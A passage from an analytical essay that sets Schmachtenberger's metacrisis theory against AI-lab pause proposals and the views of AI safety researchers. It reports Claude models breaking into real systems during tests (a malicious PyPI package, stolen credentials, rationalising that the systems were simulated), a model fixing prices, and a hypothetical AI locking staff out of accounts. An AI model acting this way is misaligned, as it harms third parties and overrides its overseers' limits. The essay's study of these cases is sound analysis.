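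Amodei did ask for that in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, were among those who backed him. Amodei said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Schmachtenberger was already calling that year for an agreement to slow down. Amodei's point about research is fair, but treaties and inspection systems take years to set up, which is a reason to start early.

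In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that it would also let the government block training or releases, and would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. A 90-day wait would limit each company to about four rounds of such self-improvement a year. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold, which is close to Schmachtenberger's burden of proof. But Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, while Schmachtenberger worries about what its operators would do with it if they could control it.

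These appeals support his claim that leaders feel unable to slow down alone. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, was not persuaded. He replied that the companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, an article on the conservative site Townhall. Sacks has a point, since Anthropic had recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. But a company that can survive a six-week delay might not survive a year's. Companies that agree to restrict their work may also break competition law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need the government's support for legal reasons.

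The same appeals count against Schmachtenberger's suspicion that leaders will not try to restrain a race they might win, since competitors jointly asked for rules that would bind all of them. He could answer that they want to end the race within their own country but still win the one against other countries. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep restricting exports to China while seeking a safety agreement with it. His position is much closer to the inevitability argument than to the power-sharing Schmachtenberger has in mind. It is also a more modest request, which governments may be more likely to grant.

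Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but firms with many small models can't. Schmachtenberger had warned in 2023 that the early winners would shape the law to suit themselves, but he expected them to do it by playing down the risks, and in 2026 they were emphasising them. Exempting small developers would answer much of Sacks's objection, although small models that anyone can download and alter carry dangers too.

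Schmachtenberger also said in 2023 that governments are caught in the race too, because they want the economic growth and fear that China would not follow their rules. The US government's response is consistent with this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early December, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement. But officials may have thought the danger was smaller than Amodei did, so their inaction does not prove that they felt trapped.

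They have acted when they saw a threat to national security. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. Some states have gone further than Congress. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". California's law shows that a government can bind rival developers without first making them wise, though requiring them to publish safety plans does not limit how fast they may build.

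## How AI safety researchers answer him, and where they have moved closer

The "warning shot" that alarmed the state legislators was AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. Schmachtenberger's argument does not depend on that danger, but he accepts Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that an AGI with goals of its own could kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on that risk. In 2023, Schmachtenberger urged Hagens's listeners to watch Yudkowsky's interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in which Yudkowsky surprised the hosts by saying that everyone was going to die. For a simpler explanation, he recommended Robert Miles's short videos.

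### An AI that disobeys and an AI that obeys

In Schmachtenberger and Hagens's discussion, a narrow AI serves somebody's purposes, while a general AI could set its own goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and money, so a general AI would try to get them, and it might learn far faster than the people trying to stop it. Schmachtenberger compares the position humanity would then be in to that of animals in factory farms today. He counts this as one risk within the metacrisis.

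Suppose a shipping company asks an AI to cut its fuel bill. A disobedient AI might lock the staff out of the company's accounts so that nobody could interrupt its work. An obedient one might order the cheapest legal fuel for the whole fleet, as the company's rivals are doing, even though that fuel is also the dirtiest. Better training could prevent the lockout, but even perfect training would not solve the dirty fuel problem, which would need a rule covering every shipping company.

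A race makes both dangers worse, because developers in a hurry have less time to find out whether their AI will obey. Yudkowsky also blames the money, and in the clip that opens the Bankless interview he worries about the "vast quantities of money being blindly and helplessly piled into" AI.

### Whether the question can wait

Many researchers in Yudkowsky's circle think it is too early to ask whom an AI should be aligned with, because nobody yet knows how to align a powerful AI with anyone. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes their impatience with people who raise the question, whom they see as "fighting over the poisoned banana". Carlsmith partly agrees, because the question could divide people who need to cooperate, and it could speed up the AI race by making each side fear that the other will choose the AI's values.

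Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the same reply on The Great Simplification in November 2025. He told Hagens that an AI that followed a company's instructions exactly would raise a hard question about who gets to instruct it, but that this would be "so much better than the problem we actually have". Soares separates three questions: whether the people in charge are trying to do good, whether they are wise enough to ask for something with good consequences, and whether they can make an AI that does what they ask. Schmachtenberger is mostly concerned with the first two, while Soares thinks the third is the deepest.

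Soares's reason is that developers grow an AI rather than design it. An automatic process adjusts about a trillion numbers until the AI performs well, and nobody understands the result. The AI tends to acquire drives towards whatever accompanied success in training, which may differ from what its makers wanted. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Soares sees a similar gap in chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, even though the same chatbots say, when asked, that doing so is wrong.

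Schmachtenberger's focus on operators makes more sense the more likely alignment is to succeed, as some invented numbers show. Let *p* be the chance that developers can make a powerful AI obey, and *q* the chance that its operators would then use it well. The chance of a good outcome is *p* × *q*. If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, that comes to 5 per cent. Adding ten points to *p* raises it to 10 per cent, but adding ten points to *q* raises it only to 6, so someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless should work on that first. If *p* is already 90 per cent, the same additions give 50 and 54 per cent, so someone who thinks alignment is going well should worry about the operators. Schmachtenberger could add that an AI race lowers both *p* and *q*, so slowing it would raise both.

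Soares no longer puts technical work first. He spent ten years on it because it looked easier than persuading people to stop, but AI advanced too quickly, and he now campaigns for a worldwide halt. Like Schmachtenberger, he wants an agreement that binds everyone, but they disagree about why there isn't one. Soares thinks the heads of AI companies are trapped in a race, but that governments mostly don't understand the danger yet. His explanation is plausible for the danger he has in mind. If every leader believed that a superintelligence would kill whoever built it, none would expect to gain by building it first. But an obedient AI would benefit whoever built it first, so explaining its dangers would not be enough to stop the race.

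They also disagree about what happens if humanity avoids superintelligence. Soares is fairly optimistic that people can muddle through AI's other harms, while Schmachtenberger expects the same pressures to produce some other catastrophe.

Yudkowsky has argued that an extremely powerful AI whose values differed slightly from ours could make the future worthless, because goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary cases can lead to very different ones when someone pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith applies this reasoning to people, whose values also differ. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible will both feed the hungry. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might end all life in it.

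Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a rogue AI. But he concludes from the comparison that alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power, since people with different values live together largely because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. He also warns that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if all the powerful AIs were indifferent to them. His view is close to Schmachtenberger's reason for wanting a third attractor, in which nobody rules everyone but rivals do not wreck the world either.

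### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident,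 Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one.

Anthropic found two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept going when this could hurt someone. The company's checks before release had not indicated anything so serious, and it could not find a single root cause. This supports Soares's view of the problem, because one of the leading developers could not get its models to respect a limit that a human tester would have taken for granted.

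But the models showed no sign of pursuing any goal beyond the task. They kept trying to solve the exercise, except when some tried to abandon it, and they didn't hide what they had done. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The models pursued a narrow goal and caused harm that the goal didn't account for, much as Schmachtenberger says companies do. It was still a failure of technical alignment, because Anthropic did not want its models to attack real companies.

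Technical work seems to have helped. In one simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that the models may behave differently in the real world. A faulty set-up also cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it again took unauthorised actions.

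### Who makes it steerable and who steers

Another reply is that Schmachtenberger expects technical research to also solve a problem that belongs to AI governance, the field concerned with laws, treaties and company rules. Technical researchers can make AI steerable while people in governance work out who should steer it, just as engineers make sure that a car's steering works and traffic law settles who may drive and how fast.

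Schmachtenberger answers that the same incentives shape both technical alignment and regulation, since the company that pays the engineers also lobbies the lawmakers. Methods for controlling AI may therefore be ready long before laws governing its use.

He gives a good reason to expect governance to arrive late, but his own remedies also need technical research. A regulator cannot ask developers to show that an AI is safe unless somebody knows how to test it, and an inspector cannot enforce a treaty about a model without being able to tell what the model is doing. Much also depends on who gets to use the research. Anthropic could have kept its investigation of the break-ins private, but it agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, access to the transcripts and to its employees for at least eight weeks. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a law could require it of every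 developer.

### AI that answers to more than its operators

Some researchers question Schmachtenberger's assumption that an aligned AI has to serve the people who direct it. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an alternative called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. One of his aims was to remove a reason to fight over who builds the AI, since everyone's wishes would count no matter who built it.

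The proposal depends on people's wishes agreeing after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Competition is also a problem, because a company that built such an AI would give up the chance to use it for its own benefit, while a rival with an obedient AI would not. Outsiders would find it hard to check which kind either company had built. Yudkowsky has since come to think that nobody could get such an AI right on the first attempt.

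Developers have adopted a more modest version in published documents that limit what anyone may ask of their models. OpenAI's Model Spec places the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions above those of individual users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

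These documents show that an aligned AI doesn't have to do whatever a customer wants. But a company facing competition still writes the document, trains the model on it and can revise it if the limits become too expensive. Publishing the document helps a little, because staff and customers can see what has changed. Training can also fail to make the model follow the document. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

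David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, has a more ambitious hope. Until 2026, he directed a British government research programme that sought to keep advanced AI contained and use it only for products that come with proofs of safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says AI can learn to recognise what is good. He defines wisdom as the ability to judge accurately whether moral claims are true. To develop it, he proposes training models more heavily on the most profound texts of the world's wisdom traditions. He calls this "so easy" and says Anthropic has begun to do it.

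Schmachtenberger also thinks wisdom involves seeing that one's own interests do not really conflict with everyone else's. He takes this partly from the physicist David Bohm, who traced humanity's problems to a habit of perceiving parts instead of wholes. But he believes the wisest kind of perception does not pass through words or symbols. If he is right, a model could learn to write like a wise person without gaining that kind of perception.

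They disagree more deeply about competition. Dalrymple argues that humans came to dominate because they understood and cooperated with one another, and that cultures with good norms could "repel enemies and produce wealth and produce children and grow". He thinks different cultures discovered the same moral truths over thousands of years, much as the Babylonians and the Chinese both discovered the quadratic equation. In Schmachtenberger's story of the plough, the growing culture wins for the same reasons, and the more restrained one disappears. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within them, but a group can treat its own members well and still be merciless to its neighbours, so a culture's survival is weak evidence that its norms are good for outsiders.

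Dalrymple would counter misbehaving AI with a coalition of wise AIs, with between five and 31 centres of power. If each of 20 AIs has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he says, a majority will never defect. That is right if they fail independently, since the chance of 11 or more defecting on the same day is far below one in a billion billion. If a shared flaw makes them all defect together, the chance of a majority defecting is one in 1,000 a day, or about 31 per cent over a year. Dalrymple therefore wants models from several companies, so that one company's bad training decision cannot corrupt the majority. Schmachtenberger worries that competition pushes all the companies towards similar bad decisions.

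The coalition also has to survive in a market. Dalrymple expects the businesses that buy AI to join because they will profit from membership, but he admits that honest agents would start at a disadvantage and that his account of how the coalition would form has "a bit of a gap". He is far more hopeful than Soares about making AI good, and puts the chance of doom below 5 per cent. But he still worries about who will end up with power, and sees a 20 or 30 per cent chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of it.

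### Similar conclusions from inside the field

In 2025, several groups of researchers argued that AI could do great harm without rebelling. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives both a reason to treat people tolerably well. That reason weakens as AI takes over people's work. Companies that need fewer workers could use their profits to influence politics, and governments that need fewer taxpayers could ignore voters. People might permanently lose their influence without any single AI seizing it.

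Schmachtenberger says that narrow goals have guided large societies for thousands of years, which makes it puzzling that many people's lives have improved so much. His account doesn't explain this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that institutions with narrow goals still depended on people and so had to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content. Their explanation also suggests why AI might differ from earlier tools, which made workers more productive but seldom unnecessary.

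"Full-Stack Alignment", by Joe Edelman and colleagues, comes closest to his central claim. They argue that an AI that perfectly follows the intentions of the organisation running it can still cause harm if the organisation's goals conflict with what other people value. They want to align institutions and AI together, using richer descriptions of people's values that would separate what someone lastingly cares about from what he happens to click on. Schmachtenberger doubts that any list of measures could be complete. Their approach could produce a better list, but someone would still have to persuade a profitable company to use it.

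Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, examined how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but a leader with obedient AI could do without them. The researchers also warn that someone could secretly train an AI to be loyal to him, or keep the most powerful systems for himself. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems more widely. These proposals are much more specific than Schmachtenberger's plans for avoiding tyranny, and a government could adopt them without first redesigning democracy.

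None of this is evidence that Schmachtenberger influenced them. Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander had made races and Moloch familiar in AI safety long before 2025. Jonah Wilberg, who has written on theories of the metacrisis, himself connected Schmachtenberger's theory to full-stack alignment and to the research on coups. In *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls the theory "unexplored" in AI safety and governance despite the similarities, and says he found only a few comments and references to it there.

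The essay grew out of a talk. In the slides, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) reviews what Schmachtenberger could contribute. He marks the list of catastrophic threats, the role of Moloch and the special danger of AI as already well known in the field. He considers the idea that civilisation itself is misaligned to be newer, because most writers on AI governance assume that modern society has brought progress on the whole. He also thinks the field should give as much attention to preventing tyranny as it already gives to preventing uncoordinated catastrophe.

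Wilberg makes one claim that counts against the theory, which is that Alexander's 14 examples of Moloch have no common mechanism. He distinguishes perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection, which have different remedies. Rivals can end a race by agreement, but an agency that rewards its managers for the wrong thing can change its rules on its own. If Wilberg is right, the metacrisis has several causes that often occur together, and people may be able to address some of them separately.

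In the online discussion of the talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, another participant asked what a properly aligned civilisation would look like and whether there had ever been one. Wilberg shared some of his doubts about the word "civilisation" and had written "global system" in the essay instead. The question still applies to a global system, since calling it misaligned implies a standard that it fails to meet.
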